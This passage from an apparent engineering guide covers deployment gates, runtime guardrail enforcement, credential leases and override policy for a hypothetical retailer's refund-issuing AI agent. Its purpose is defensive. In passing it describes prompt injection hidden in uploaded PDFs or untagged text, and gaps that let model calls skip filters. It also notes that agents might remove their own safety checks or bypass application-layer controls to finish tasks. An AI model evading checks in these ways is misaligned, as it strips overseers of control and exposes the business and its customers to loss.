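1. **The request arrives.** The pipeline asks the API server to create a pod from the agent's image, the stored package from which Kubernetes starts a container.
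2. **The API server completes the request.** Some controllers may change it, for instance by filling in default settings. The controllers that only check requests run afterwards, so they see the final version.
3. **A program evaluates the policy.** The API server sends the policy service a description of the pod, the name of the user and a random identifier. The service replies with the same identifier and either "true" or "false", and it can add a message that explains a refusal.
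4. **The API server accepts or refuses.** A single refusal from any controller ends the request. If there is none, the API server stores the pod and Kubernetes starts it.
5. **The API server logs the result.**

Kubernetes' *Dynamic Admission Control* also describes a counter that separates refusals under a policy from refusals caused by an error in the policy service. When a deployment is blocked, the team can use this counter to see whether to repair the agent or the gate.

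Admission control covers requests to create, change or delete things in the cluster, not the agent's later requests to the payment system.

Four tools are common choices for the policy step:

- **Open Policy Agent** evaluates rules in its own language, Rego. Firms use it in pipelines as well as at admission, and the payments company Square built its own admission controller on it.
- **Kyverno** works with policies in YAML, the file format that Kubernetes users already write. It can verify the signatures and attestations that belong to an image.
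- **ValidatingAdmissionPolicy** comes with Kubernetes. The API server evaluates short expressions itself and doesn't call an outside service. Such a policy can check an image's name, but it can't fetch an attestation from somewhere else.
- **Binary Authorization** is a Google Cloud service that refuses container images without the attestations that the customer's policy requires. It suits firms that already run their software on Google's platforms.

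Ready-made rules for these tools mostly protect the machines. CNCF describes using Kyverno to reject AI agents' pods that run with root privileges or can open sensitive directories on the host. Those rules limit the damage a hijacked agent could do to the cluster, but they wouldn't stop it from paying out a $5,000 refund, so the retailer has to write its own rule for that.

### A policy for the refund agent

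This Kyverno policy blocks deployment of the retailer's agent unless the release has one attestation for the refund cap and another for the monitor. The payments team's system signs the attestation for the cap, and the security team's test service signs the one for the monitor.

```yaml
apiVersion: policies.kyverno.io/v1
kind: ImageValidatingPolicy
metadata:
  name: refund-agent-controls
spec:
  validationActions: [Deny]
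  failurePolicy: Fail
  matchConstraints:
    resourceRules:
      - apiGroups: ['']
        apiVersions: ['v1']
        operations: ['CREATE', 'UPDATE']
        resources: ['pods']
  matchImageReferences:
    - glob: 'registry.example.com/refund-agent*'
  credentials:
    secrets: [registry-login]
  attestors:
    - name: payments
      cosign:
        key:
          data: |
            (payments team's public key)
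    - name: security
      cosign:
        key:
          data: |
            (security team's public key)
  attestations:
    - name: refundCap
      intoto:
        type: 'retailer.example/refund-cap-passed/v1'
    - name: monitor
      intoto:
        type: 'retailer.example/monitor-passed/v1'
  validations:
    - expression: >-
        images.containers.map(image,
        verifyAttestationSignatures(image,
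        attestations.refundCap,
        [attestors.payments])).all(e, e > 0)
      message: 'No valid refund-cap attestation'
    - expression: >-
        images.containers.map(image,
        verifyAttestationSignatures(image,
        attestations.monitor,
        [attestors.security])).all(e, e > 0)
      message: 'No valid monitor attestation'
```

The first half applies the policy whenever somebody creates or changes a pod that uses the agent's image. The second half lists two trusted keys and two kinds of evidence. Each expression at the end requires at least one valid signature from the right team. `registry-login` refers to the password for the retailer's private image store. Without it, Kyverno couldn't fetch the attestations and would refuse every release.

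The format follows Kyverno's *ImageValidatingPolicy*. Older guides use ClusterPolicy, a type that Kyverno (2026) deprecated in August and expects to remove in version 1.20, estimated for November. A retailer that still depends on ClusterPolicy has to rewrite its policies before upgrading to that version, which could arrive during the busy holiday shopping season.

On Thursday the pipeline submits release A, which has both attestations. Suppose the team had instead submitted release B, an edited version with a new digest, so both tests must run again. The cap passes its test. The monitor's test alert goes to an engineer who doesn't answer within ten minutes, so the test service issues no attestation for the monitor.

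| | Release A | Release B |
|---|---|---|
| Refund-cap attestation | Signed by payments | Signed by payments |
| Monitor attestation | Signed by security | None |
| First expression | True | True |
| Second expression | True | False |
| Result | The pod starts | Refused: "No valid monitor attestation" |

The policy checks that an attestation exists and who signed it, but not whether the test passed or the attestation has expired. The test services must therefore issue these two attestation types only after a pass, and record failures under another type. A longer policy could check both the result and the expiry time by reading the attestation's contents with Kyverno's `extractPayload` function.

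The attestations cover only the image, so the retailer should build the prompt into the image or have another rule check the prompt file.

An image called "support-bot" doesn't match the name pattern, so it would start unchecked. A second policy should refuse every image in that part of the cluster that isn't on an approved list. Checks that apply only to items with a certain label have a similar problem, according to the Kubernetes documentation, because users can skip them by changing the label.

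`Deny` makes Kyverno block the pod. With `Audit` instead, Kyverno would record the missing attestation and let the pod start. Kyverno's sample policy for requiring a vulnerability scan uses `Audit`, so a team that copies it gets a gate with the same fault as the refund cap in recording mode. Similarly, Kubernetes' *Validating Admission Policy* explains that a ValidatingAdmissionPolicy has no effect until somebody also creates a binding, a second file that specifies where the policy applies.

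It is still sensible to start a new rule in a recording mode. Square's *Kube-Policies* describes moving each policy from monitoring to warnings to refusals, and trying each stage in development before production. Square also tests its policies with valid, invalid and malformed requests. The retailer should reach the refusal stage well before Black Friday, then submit a release with no attestations and confirm that the cluster refuses it.

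An administrator can also delete the policy. *Manifest-Based Admission Control* (Kubernetes, 2026) describes a new way to load policies from files on the API server's disk. Nobody can remove those policies through the API, and they can protect other policies from changes. But the feature is in alpha, an early test stage, and is off by default in version 1.36. For now, most firms would do better to limit who has administrator rights and to send an alert when a policy disappears.

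### When the policy service is down

The API server waits ten seconds for the policy service unless the firm sets another limit. The `failurePolicy` setting applies only if the call to the service fails with an error or times out. `Fail`, the default, rejects the request, and `Ignore` lets it through. A release that the service has checked and refused is blocked with either setting.

Suppose the policy service crashes at 11:00 on Black Friday and stays down for half an hour. The agent's eight running copies keep running, because admission control applies only when a pod starts or changes. But customers are arriving quickly, so Kubernetes tries to start twelve more copies, each of which needs admission.

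If the gate fails closed, the eight copies can serve only 40% of the customers. If 2,000 people ask for help in that half-hour, 1,200 get no answer. If 5% of those each abandon an order that would have earned the retailer $40, the retailer loses $2,400.

If the gate fails open, the twelve copies start, but so would anything else people submit, including a hurried repair that leaves the refund cap off. Such a release would keep running after the policy service recovers. In the approver's example, launching with a faulty cap had an expected cost of $100,000. On these invented figures, failing closed is cheaper if the chance of a faulty release starting during the outage exceeds 2.4%. The chance could well be below 2.4% in a change freeze, when few people release anything. It would be much higher if somebody had crashed the policy service on purpose.

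Failing closed can also prolong an outage. Kubernetes' *Admission Webhook Good Practices* describes a policy service that has to admit its own pods. If its machine fails, the service can't move to another one because its own rule rejects the replacement pod. The guide recommends exempting the part of the cluster where the service runs. Square also worries that a policy might block the rollback needed to end an outage.

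The same guide advises firms to let controllers that modify requests fail open, and to enforce the rule with a separate check afterwards. This advice doesn't apply to a retailer whose only check is the one that looks for attestations.

The retailer can avoid most of this dilemma by treating new releases and extra copies differently. The gate verifies a release's attestations once and adds its digest to a list of approved releases. A ValidatingAdmissionPolicy, which runs inside the API server, then checks each new pod against the list. If the signature service goes down, Kubernetes can still start more copies of an approved release or return to an earlier one on the list, but new releases have to wait. Anyone who can edit the list can launch anything, so only the gate's account should have that right. The gate also has to remove releases from the list if they turn out to be unsafe.

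### Knight Capital's eighth server

Admission control checks each copy of an agent as it starts, so it misses any copy that nobody restarts. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order by the SEC, the US securities regulator, describes how the American trading firm lost more than $460 million in 2012 after its staff failed to update one of eight servers.

Knight was preparing for a new trading programme that opened on 1 August. From 27 July its staff installed new code in stages on the servers that sent orders to the stock exchanges. A technician didn't copy the code to the eighth server. Knight had no written procedure requiring a second person to check, and nobody noticed.

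The eighth server still held a function that Knight had stopped using in 2003. In 2005, Knight moved the counter that stopped this function when an order was complete, and did not retest the function. The new code reused the old function's on-switch for a different purpose. When the market opened, seven servers handled the new orders correctly. On the eighth, the orders started the old function, which kept buying and selling because the counter no longer stopped it.

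In about 45 minutes, Knight made over 4 million trades while trying to fill 212 customer orders. Before the market opened, an internal system had sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the error, but Knight hadn't designed them as alerts and nobody acted on them. Knight later agreed to pay a $12 million penalty without admitting or denying the findings (SEC, 2013).

The SEC thought a simple double-check of the installation could have caught the missed server. A gate that checked only new installations would not have caught it, because nobody asked to install anything on that eighth server. The check has to start from a list of every server that should have the new version and confirm which version each one is running.

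The retailer needs such a list for its controls as well as for its agent. Suppose the refund cap runs on eight servers and one is still in recording mode. A load balancer, which spreads requests over the servers, sends each of the gate's probes to one of them at random. One probe has a 7/8 chance of missing the faulty server, and ten probes have a 26% chance of all missing it. The gate would need 23 random probes to bring that chance below 5%. Eight probes are enough if the gate addresses each server directly.

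Knight's attempted repair made things worse. Its staff removed the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly, where the old function was also present, and those servers began to malfunction in the same way. A retailer that plans to fall back on last month's version should test it with this month's settings first. If the old version uses a different name for the cap's setting, reinstalling it may switch the cap off.

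Knight's order router was conventional software with no AI model, so the case is evidence about installation rather than about agents. According to the SEC, Knight's review of its controls the year before mostly listed the existing controls and confirmed that they worked, without considering what would happen if the order router malfunctioned. The retailer's list of five controls could have the same weakness.

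### Agents on somebody else's platform

The retailer's marketing team might build a second agent by filling in forms in a no-code service, then connect it to the payment system so that it can compensate customers for late parcels. The vendor would run the agent on its own machines. None of the four checks would apply, because there would be no code to review, the retailer's pipeline would not run, and no pod would start on the retailer's cluster.

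The retailer does control the connection to its payment system, so it can move the gate there. The payments team gives the hosted agent its own credential, which works only through the refund cap and, at first, only on dummy orders. The gate runs its usual probes of the cap, the monitor and the log, and opens the credential to real orders only after they pass. The marketing team can finish the agent without asking anybody, but the agent can't pay out money until the probes pass.

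This covers less than a gate on the retailer's own platform, because the vendor can change the model or its own software after the tests. Revoking the credential stops the refunds, but the agent can keep making false promises to customers until somebody removes the chat window from the website. The conversation log may also belong to the vendor. Before signing the contract, the retailer should ask whether it can keep the model version from changing, export the log and switch the agent off.

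The hardest case is a hosted agent whose vendor also owns the tool that moves money, such as a help-desk service that issues store credit itself. The retailer can set and test the vendor's limit, but it can't confirm that the limit covers every way the agent can issue credit. It would be reasonable to restrict such an agent to looking up orders unless the vendor provides evidence that the limit covers them all.

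### Agents that nobody registered

A gate can block only deployments that someone submits to it. An employee who is behind on refund claims might connect a personal AI agent to his staff account, perhaps without thinking of it as a deployment. The payment system then records his name on every refund the agent issues, and the agent isn't on any list of agents.

The retailer can look for such agents in several records:

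- It can compare the credentials that are able to move money with the list of registered agents.
- It can search expense claims for AI subscriptions, and network logs for traffic to model providers.
- It can look for refunds that no person could have typed, such as forty in a minute from one account.
- Kyverno can scan pods that are already running, which would find agents that started on the cluster before the policy existed.

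An agent on a home laptop that the employee pays for himself could escape all of these except the third, and it would escape that too if it worked slowly.

Some controls don't depend on finding the agent. If the payment system applies the $200 cap to every account, including those of human staff, the cap also applies to an unregistered agent. The monitor also counts the agent's refunds. But the agent still has no filter, and the retailer has no record of what it told customers.

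The retailer can also reduce the temptation to skip registration. If registering an agent takes three weeks and a committee review, a busy employee in November will probably not do it. A ten-minute form, with a light check for agents that only read data, would lead employees to submit more agents to the gate.

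## Keeping controls active after launch

Suppose the retailer's agent passes the gate on Thursday with all five controls active. On Friday an engineer loosens the filter because it keeps blocking customers who swear about late parcels. On Saturday the logging service crashes. The gate was right to approve the agent on Thursday, but two of the five controls are no longer active. Admission control doesn't detect either change, because it checks a copy of the agent only when that copy starts.

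### How an approved agent drifts

Configuration drift is the gradual divergence of live settings from approved ones. The retailer's own staff cause some of it. For example, an engineer left the refund cap in recording mode after the load test.

Suppliers can also make changes after launch. Turbot's *Enforce Approved Model Version for Azure AI Foundry Deployments* notes that Microsoft's Azure can automatically upgrade a deployed model to a newer version, so the retailer's model could change even if the retailer released nothing. A supplier can also add a new way to call a model. In *Implementing least privilege access for Amazon Bedrock*, AWS advises customers to review their access rules when this happens, because an existing list of forbidden calls won't include the new one.

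Customers' messages also change, so a miss rate measured for the filter in October may not hold on Black Friday. When the mix of inputs shifts, *SAGE* treats any statistical guarantee that assumed the old mix as lapsed until somebody tests again.

The retailer can't prevent all this, but it can block the agent from acting when a control stops working. It can require the filter on every call to the model, give the agent credentials that expire unless its controls keep passing their checks, and withdraw approval when the release changes.

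### Requiring the filter on every model call

An agent calls its model at every step, and the platform hosting the model can require each call to pass through a filter. Amazon, Microsoft and Google all offer something like this, though each leaves different gaps.

Amazon Bedrock is AWS's service for calling models from several developers, and its filters are called guardrails. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails announces IAM Policy-based enforcement to deliver safe AI interactions* (2025) explains that an administrator can use an access policy to make Bedrock refuse any request that doesn't specify a required guardrail. The policy should also require a numbered version of the guardrail, because nobody can change a numbered version. Three of the five sample policies in the announcement accept the working draft, so somebody could weaken the filter and every call would still comply with the policy.

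A request can name the right guardrail and satisfy the access policy but still leave text unchecked. Developers can put tags around the parts of a prompt that the guardrail should read, and AWS acknowledges that a user could leave harmful text outside the tags. The guardrail still checks the whole reply. Forgetting the tags can be worse because, according to AWS's *Detect prompt attacks with Amazon Bedrock Guardrails*, the filter for prompt attacks does nothing in one common type of call unless the developer tags the customer's text. Without those tags, a compliant request could carry a prompt injection to the model.

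The access policy also breaks AWS's own service for building agents. That service makes several model calls in the background, and Bedrock rejects the ones that don't include the guardrail. AWS suggests giving the service a separate role, so the strict policy doesn't cover agents built with it.

AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails supports cross-account safeguards with centralized control and management* describes a newer option, generally available since April 2026. Bedrock applies a chosen guardrail to every model call in an account or organisation, instead of refusing calls that lack one. If a request names another guardrail, Bedrock applies both, and the stricter rule takes effect. Administrators can also make Bedrock ignore the developers' tags and check everything.

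The retailer could still configure enforcement incorrectly. AWS's *Apply cross-account safeguards with Amazon Bedrock Guardrails enforcements* (2026, preview version) tells administrators to set the tag option to "ignore", but its sample policy sets it to "honor", so anyone who copies the sample leaves the gap open. Administrators also have to switch enforcement on in every region, and a retailer that moves its traffic to another region during an outage could end up running without the filter. By contrast, a mistyped guardrail name fails closed, making every Bedrock call in the organisation fail, according to AWS's *Best practices for using Amazon Bedrock policies*.

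On Azure, administrators can set minimum guardrail controls that every model deployment in a subscription must meet to count as compliant. But the built-in content-filter policies in Microsoft's policy reference, which are still in preview, offer only two effects, "Audit" and "Disabled". A deployment's filter can block messages, but these policies can only report that the filter is too weak. They don't stop the deployment from answering customers, so the retailer would need its own program to read the compliance report and act on it.

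Google Cloud's *Integrate Model Armor with Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform* describes floor settings, which apply Google's filter, Model Armor, to every standard call to a Gemini model within a project, even if the developer leaves it out. When an administrator turns this on from the command line, the filter by default inspects messages without blocking them, which is the same fault as a refund cap set only to record violations.

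A request can replace the floor settings with its own template. Google Cloud's *Configure floor settings* explains that Model Armor rejects new or edited templates that are less strict than the floor, which limits this risk. But a project can override or disable the floor settings it inherits from the rest of the firm. The integration doesn't screen uploaded documents such as PDFs, so a customer could hide instructions in a PDF receipt. Google Cloud also lists the integration's coverage as non-streaming, which excludes replies sent piece by piece.

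The most serious gap is that when Model Armor is unreachable or returns an error, the platform skips the check and lets the call continue. Google Cloud presents this as a design for high availability, and it may be the right choice for a chatbot that recommends shoes. For the retailer, it means that calls go through without the mandatory filter whenever Model Armor fails.

These services also cover only part of what the retailer needs. They screen text sent to and from a model on their own platform. They don't check whether the refund cap works or whether anyone is reading the monitor's alerts, and they don't screen calls to another company's model.

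### A lease on the agent's credentials

A lease is a permission that expires unless something renews it. The retailer can put one on the credential that lets its agent issue refunds. A small health-check service, separate from the agent, tests the controls and renews the lease only if they all pass. The gateway in front of the payment system checks the lease and refuses refunds once it has expired.

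Suppose each renewal lasts 60 seconds and the gateway rechecks the lease every 10 seconds. In the worst case:

1. At 12:00:00 the health service finds every control working and renews the lease until 12:01:00.
2. A moment later the refund cap fails, so the health service stops renewing.
3. Just before 12:01:00 the gateway checks the lease and finds it still valid.
4. Just before 12:01:10 the gateway checks again, finds that the lease has expired and refuses all further refunds.

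The agent can therefore act for at most about 70 seconds after the cap fails. The limit is *L* + *g*, where *L* is the length of the lease and *g* is the gap between the gateway's checks. The delay is usually shorter. If the health service renews the lease every 20 seconds, a failure at a random time leaves between 40 and 60 seconds on the lease, and the average delay is about 55 seconds.

This assumes that the health service has fresh results each time it renews. If it tests the cap only once a minute, it may renew on a result that is almost a minute old, and the limit becomes about 130 seconds. The test also has to probe the cap itself, because a cap in recording mode would pass a check that only confirms the program is running.

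At a busy moment the agent might pay 20 refunds a minute, or about 23 in 70 seconds. If a fraud ring got all of them at $600 each, the retailer would lose about $14,000. An ordinary credential can last much longer than the lease in this example. AWS (2025), for instance, offers short-term keys for Bedrock that remain valid for up to 12 hours, more than 600 times as long.

The retailer should also have the health service send a stop message as soon as a control fails, because the message could take effect within a second. But the fault that broke the cap may also have broken the network or the health service and kept the message from arriving, so the retailer still needs the lease, which expires without any message.

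A lease can also stop a healthy agent. Suppose the health service tries to renew the lease every 20 seconds, and 1% of attempts fail for trivial reasons such as a dropped connection. With a 20-second lease, a single failure stops the agent, so it would stop about 43 times a day. A 60-second lease runs out only after three failures in a row, which would happen about once in eight months if failures were independent. Real failures come in clusters, so the agent would stop more often than that, but the extra 40 seconds would still spare the retailer many needless stops.

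Some controls can't be tested every minute. Nobody will answer a test alert that often, so the lease can depend on whether refund data is reaching the monitor and whether the alerting system accepts a test message. The test that requires a person to reply can run once a day, and its result can expire after 36 hours.

A lease also limits the risk from Google's decision to fail open, which lets the agent keep running when Model Armor is down. The health service can send the agent's model a known bad message every minute. If Model Armor is down, the message gets through, the probe fails, and the agent soon loses its ability to pay refunds.

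### When a change revokes the approval

An agent's behavior can change even while every control passes its probes. If Azure upgrades the model overnight, the cap still blocks $200.01 and the log still records everything, but nobody has tested how often the new model grants a false claim for $60. So the retailer needs a rule that withdraws the approval after a material change.

For this agent, a change is material if it could affect what the agent can do or tends to do, or whether a control would stop it. By that definition, the retailer might sort changes like this:

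| Change | Material? | What has to happen |
|---|---|---|
| New wording in the prompt, or in the refund policy that the agent quotes | Yes | The whole gate |
| A new model version, including an automatic upgrade | Yes | The whole gate |
| A new tool, or wider permissions for an old one | Yes | A new risk tier if needed, then the whole gate |
| A higher refund cap, a looser filter, or a control in recording mode | Yes | The whole gate |
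| A lower refund cap that the gate has already tested | No | The cap's probes |
| A new password for the logging service | No | The log's probe |
| More copies of the approved release | No | A check against the list of approved releases |

If fraud breaks out on Black Friday, somebody may want to cut the cap to $50 within minutes, and a rule that took the agent offline for that change would penalize caution. The retailer can have the gate test the agent beforehand with caps of $200, $100 and $50, and let the person on call switch between them.

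Digests reveal any change to the release package. Detecting changes to live settings requires a program that repeatedly compares them with the approved settings, and vendors sell such checks. The rule in Datadog's *IAM customer managed policies should enforce Bedrock Guardrails at runtime invocation* fails if an access policy allows model calls without requiring a guardrail. Turbot's rules can check that an Azure deployment uses the approved model version, or enforce that version. Enforcement is better here, because preventing an upgrade is less disruptive than stopping the agent after one.

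Revocation affects customers differently depending on where the change happened. When a developer submits a new prompt, the old version keeps serving customers while the gate tests the new one. But changing a live setting alters the agent customers are already using, which leaves no approved version running. The retailer then has to withdraw the refund credential until the setting is restored or the changed agent passes. After restoring a setting, the team may have to wait before testing it, because Google Cloud tells administrators to allow a few minutes for changed floor settings to take effect, and an immediate probe could test the old ones.

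If correcting a spelling mistake takes an afternoon, developers will save up their edits and release twenty at once, and a failed test will then be harder to trace. The retailer would run this risk by treating every change as material, although that rule would be simpler and look safer. Faster tests would help more than a looser definition of a material change.

### Why enforcement sits outside the agent

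A developer could write the lease check into the agent's own program, which would verify before each refund that the lease was still valid. This would usually work, but a bug that freezes that part of the program could also stop the check, and a later rewrite could drop it without anyone noticing. An agent that can run code or edit its own settings might remove the check while trying to finish a task, especially if the check keeps producing errors.

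The agent's permissions matter as much as its code. AWS's *Set up permissions to use Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* lists the permission to apply a guardrail separately from the permissions to change or delete one. The retailer's agent needs only the permission to apply it. If an engineer also grants the others, an attacker who takes control of the agent can rewrite the guardrail so that it permits the attack.

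Controls can be enforced outside the agent, at the gateway between it and its tools. Classmethod's *I tried incorporating Bedrock Guardrails into AgentCore Policy's Cedar policies* describes the consultancy's 2026 trial of AWS's gateway. The gateway calls the Guardrails filter, compares its score with a threshold in a written policy, and allows or refuses the request, so the agent's developers don't have to code that decision themselves.

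Controls can also be enforced in the environment where the agent runs. In September 2026, the chip maker Nvidia announced the general availability of OpenShell, open-source software that confines an agent within set boundaries. According to the announcement, as published by IT-Online, the boundary is outside both the model and the agent harness, the program that runs the model in a loop and carries out its tool calls. Nvidia says it chose this design because agents in recent security incidents had bypassed application-layer controls to complete their tasks. Nvidia has a commercial interest in this account of the incidents, but the argument for an outside boundary also applies to ordinary bugs.

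Nvidia combines OpenShell with Sentry, a watchdog that runs on a separate processor and that, according to Nvidia, neither agents nor attackers can see. Nvidia claims that Sentry stops an agent "in milliseconds" if it tries to leave its boundary, and that OpenShell adds "minimal overhead" on Nvidia's own Vera processor, but the announcement gives no measurements to support these claims. A faster watchdog also wouldn't shorten the 70 seconds in the lease example, because Sentry reacts to an agent that tries to leave its boundary, while the lease deals with a control that has stopped working. If the refund cap fails, an agent might pay out $600 without leaving its boundary.

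The retailer would still have to write the rules. A boundary that lets the agent reach the payment service doesn't distinguish a $20 refund from a $2,000 one unless someone configures it to. IT-Online mentions an integration with the workplace chat service Slack, where staff can approve or reject an agent's requests for more permissions. This is convenient, but busy staff who receive dozens of requests in an afternoon may approve them without checking, so the rules also need protection from hasty approvals.

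### Half-finished refunds

Stopping an agent can itself cause damage. To refund a late parcel, the retailer's agent asks the payment service to pay, marks the order as refunded and tells the customer. If the agent loses its credentials after the payment but before it marks the order, the refund still looks unpaid, and an employee handling the complaint may issue it again. If the agent stops before the payment goes through, the customer may already have been told that the money is on its way.

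At 20 refunds a minute, each taking 15 seconds, about five are under way at any moment. The retailer can make them safe to interrupt by moving payment and order updates from the agent to the payment service. The service gives every refund a number, blocks duplicate payments for the same number, and marks the order as refunded in the same step as the payment. Any unfinished refunds go into a queue for staff, with the conversation attached.

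A person can easily sort out five unfinished refunds, so the retailer can freeze them. An agent halfway through moving a customer database to a new system is harder to stop, because the half-moved database may be worse than either the old or the new one. Such an agent needs planned stopping points and a lease long enough for it to reach the next one. The owner then has to accept that the agent will act for longer after a control fails.

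### Shutdown or read-only service

An agent can sometimes stay in service after a control fails. In *SAGE*, monitors that detect a problem after launch may restrict the service, disable tools, switch to a safe fallback or restore an approved earlier version. The retailer already lists the controls required for each of its three risk tiers, so when a control fails, the agent can drop to the highest tier whose controls all still work.

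| Failed control | What the agent can still do |
|---|---|
| Refund cap | Prepare refunds for an employee to approve |
| Monitor | Look up orders and answer questions |
| Filter, action log or stop switch | Nothing, so the chat closes and customers get a contact form |

The gateway should enforce the lower tier by revoking credentials, because an instruction in the prompt to stop paying refunds would depend on the model obeying it when another control has already failed. During Black Friday week, the retailer might skip employee approval and go straight to read-only service if the refund cap fails, since employees approving 20 refunds a minute would soon stop reading them.

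Read-only service is usually much cheaper than a shutdown. In the earlier outage example, 2,000 people ask for help in half an hour, and a full shutdown costs $4,000. If 70% of the questions are about where a parcel is, a read-only agent can answer them, and the loss falls to $1,200.

The read-only version still has to go through the gate before launch, as its own release. An agent that loses its refund tool but keeps its old prompt could go on promising refunds it can't issue. It needs a prompt that lists what it can't do and a way to pass refund requests to staff.

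Shutdown is the better choice when the retailer suspects an attack rather than a fault. An attacker who controls a read-only agent can still collect names, addresses and orders. If somebody has deliberately switched off the refund cap, the person on call can't assume that the other controls still work, even if they passed their last probes.

The retailer also has to decide when the agent gets its refund tool back. If one successful probe is enough to restore the tool, a cap that fails every few minutes could repeatedly switch the agent between tiers, and customers would get different answers depending on when they asked. Requiring the cap to pass every probe for ten minutes would prevent most of this switching.

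## False blocks, overrides and what studies of hard stops show

The main objection to a deployment gate is that it will block good releases and people will then switch it off. A false block happens when the gate refuses a release even though all the required controls work, perhaps because a test timed out, a dummy order expired, or the gate misread a setting. In a quiet month this delays the team by an afternoon, but in the week before Black Friday it could make them miss the launch.

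### How false blocks add up

Some of the retailer's controls need more than one check. Suppose the gate runs twelve checks in total, and each wrongly fails 1% of the time. If their errors are independent, a sound release passes all twelve with a probability of 0.99^12, or about 0.886, so the gate blocks about 11% of sound releases. For *n* checks that each wrongly fail with probability *a*, the false-block rate is:

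1 − (1 − *a*)^*n*

The rate of false blocks can be much lower if the errors aren't independent. Twelve checks that always failed together, perhaps because they share a staging environment that is sometimes down, would block 1% of sound releases. The highest possible rate is 12%, when no two checks fail at once, so independence is nearly the worst case. To block only 2% of sound releases with twelve independent checks, the retailer would need each one to fail wrongly no more than about once in 600 runs.

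False blocks also lead people to distrust correct ones. Suppose that 20 of every 1,000 releases have a faulty control and the gate catches 18 of them. It also blocks 111 of the 980 sound releases, so only 18 of its 129 blocks are correct. An engineer who assumes that a block is false would be right about six times in seven. If the gate blocked only 2% of sound releases, about half of its blocks would be correct.

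The filter test can be worse than any of this if it allows no misses in 300 bad messages. Passing that test supports a miss rate below 1%, but a filter ten times better than that, which misses one message in 1,000, still has a 26% chance of missing at least one of the 300 and failing. This false-block rate falls to about 3% if the retailer sends 630 bad messages and allows two misses, and passing the longer test still supports a miss rate below 1%.

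For brief failures, such as a dropped connection, one automatic rerun is enough. If the two attempts are independent, each check's false-failure rate drops from 1% to 0.01%, and the gate's rate drops from 11% to about 0.1%. The rerun has to cover every server, as the first attempt did.

Rules that match text cause another kind of false block. *CAVA* (Wang, 2026) describes a system that checks each action an agent takes by working out what the command would do. Wang tested it on harmless commands that contain a dangerous phrase, such as a search through documentation for the command that deletes a live system. A rule that matched the whole text and a rule that looked at the first word each flagged half of these commands as dangerous, while Wang's system flagged none. Wang wrote the test set, which was very small, and Wang's company sells a product built on the design. Text matching still has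 this weakness, and a gate that searches a prompt for the word "refund" would share it.

### A hospital trial that ended early

The closest experiment comes from medicine, where hospital software warns doctors about dangerous prescriptions. Brian Strom and colleagues at the University of Pennsylvania ran a randomised trial in two Philadelphia hospitals from August 2006 to February 2007 and published it in 2010. It concerned warfarin, which prevents blood clots, and the antibiotic trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole. Patients who take both are much more likely to bleed.

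Strom's team randomly assigned 1,981 clinicians to two groups. In one, doctors who ordered the pair met what the team called a nearly hard stop. Penn Medicine, the university's health system, says the software blocked the order unless the doctor certified, by a deliberately inconvenient method, that the patient needed both drugs. According to International Business Times' *Automatic drug safety system can delay treatment*, this meant calling the pharmacy. In the other group, a pharmacist intervened, as was usual at the hospitals.

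The software raised 342 alerts. The researchers counted a response as desired if the doctor did not reorder the drug within ten minutes.

| | Nearly hard stop | Usual practice |
|---|---|---|
| Alerts | 194 | 148 |
| Desired responses | 111 (57.2%) | 20 (13.5%) |
| Patients with delayed treatment that led to the early end | 4 | None reported |

After six months, the university's review board for research on patients ended the trial. Two patients in the hard-stop group had waited for the antibiotic they needed, and two had waited for warfarin. Penn Medicine reports that none of the four came to harm, but Fierce Healthcare's *How hard or soft should a computerized physician order entry alert be?* quotes Strom saying that the stop "actually hurt people". He may have meant the delays themselves.

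The same review board had at first rejected the study because it was so sure the hard stop would work that it thought giving the other group the usual practice would be unethical. A retailer that feels equally sure about its gate should still look for side effects.

If the hard-stop group had behaved like the other group, about 26 of its alerts would have led to a desired response. The stop therefore changed roughly 85 more orders, or about 21 for each patient whose treatment it delayed. The trial doesn't show whether this was worth the delays, because it counted orders and not how many bleeds the stop prevented. Under the trial's main measure, a doctor giving up on a necessary drug also counts as a success. Despite the stop, doctors reordered the drug after 43% of the alerts.

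### What reviews of many alerts add

*Efficacy and unintended consequences of hard-stop alerts in electronic health record systems* (Powers, Shiffman and colleagues, 2018) defines a hard stop as an alert that either prevents an action or allows it only if a third party overrides the alert. This is close to a deployment gate with an override. A soft stop lets the user continue after entering a reason.

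TechTarget's *Hard Stops in EHRs, Clinical Decision Support Can Improve Care* summarises a review of 32 studies, most of which found that hard stops improved what the hospital was trying to improve. Four studies compared hard stops with soft ones, and three of them favoured the hard stop. None compared how often patients were harmed under each.

Three of the ten studies that looked at what users thought found poor acceptance. In one, doctors avoided a note template because it contained hard stops. In another, the researchers suspected that users were entering wrong data to stay under the threshold for an alert. In the third, many users took the fastest way through a compulsory pain assessment, even if the record then contradicted itself. Hospitals had better results when they involved users in the design, responded quickly to complaints and kept hard stops rare.

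A newer and broader review, *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes* (Bell, Khimji and colleagues, 2025), is less encouraging about the quality of the evidence. It covers 69 studies of prescribing alerts of all kinds, most of which fell short of the reviewers' quality criteria. Better prescribing was reported in 58 studies, including 50 of the 56 without random assignment but only 8 of the 13 randomised trials. The simplest interpretation is that alerts usually help, but by less than the average study suggests.

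A firm block changes behaviour more than a warning does, but it also causes delays and workarounds that its designers may not expect. That lesson applies to gates for AI agents, but the hospital figures don't, because a patient may need a drug within hours, while a late launch mostly costs money. Penn Medicine also reports that about 300 patients a year at its two hospitals still received both drugs, sometimes for a good reason such as having HIV. It is much harder to think of a good reason to let an agent pay refunds when its cap is broken.

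Doctors also see far more alerts than a release team sees blocks. In interviews for *Persisting workarounds in Electronic Health Record System use*, two nurses and three physicians described dismissing pop-ups. One nurse said, "At a certain point, you don't even read what the pop-up says." A team that sees one or two blocks a month will probably read them. But it has more ways around a block than a doctor does, because its engineers may be able to edit the gate.

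### How the deadline reaches the override

An override, also called break-glass access, is an authorised release despite a failed gate. Every firm needs one, since the gate will sometimes block a release wrongly when waiting is expensive. But once a gate is in place, the product manager presses whoever can grant the override instead of pressing the head of customer operations for a signature. That person faces the same unequal blame for delay and for loss as the previous approver did.

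The new approver has better information because the gate's report identifies the failed control. This helps only if people believe the report, and after a dozen false blocks the product manager can easily argue for ignoring it.

Suppose it is Tuesday, two days before the retailer's launch. The gate refuses the release because the monitor has received no refund data since the payments team changed a data feed on Monday. Engineers expect to repair the feed by Friday afternoon. If they are late, the freeze begins on Saturday and the launch moves to January, so the product manager asks for an override. The retailer could grant it on these terms:

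| Part of the override | At the retailer |
|---|---|
| Approver outside the launching team | The head of fraud, whose budget bears refund losses |
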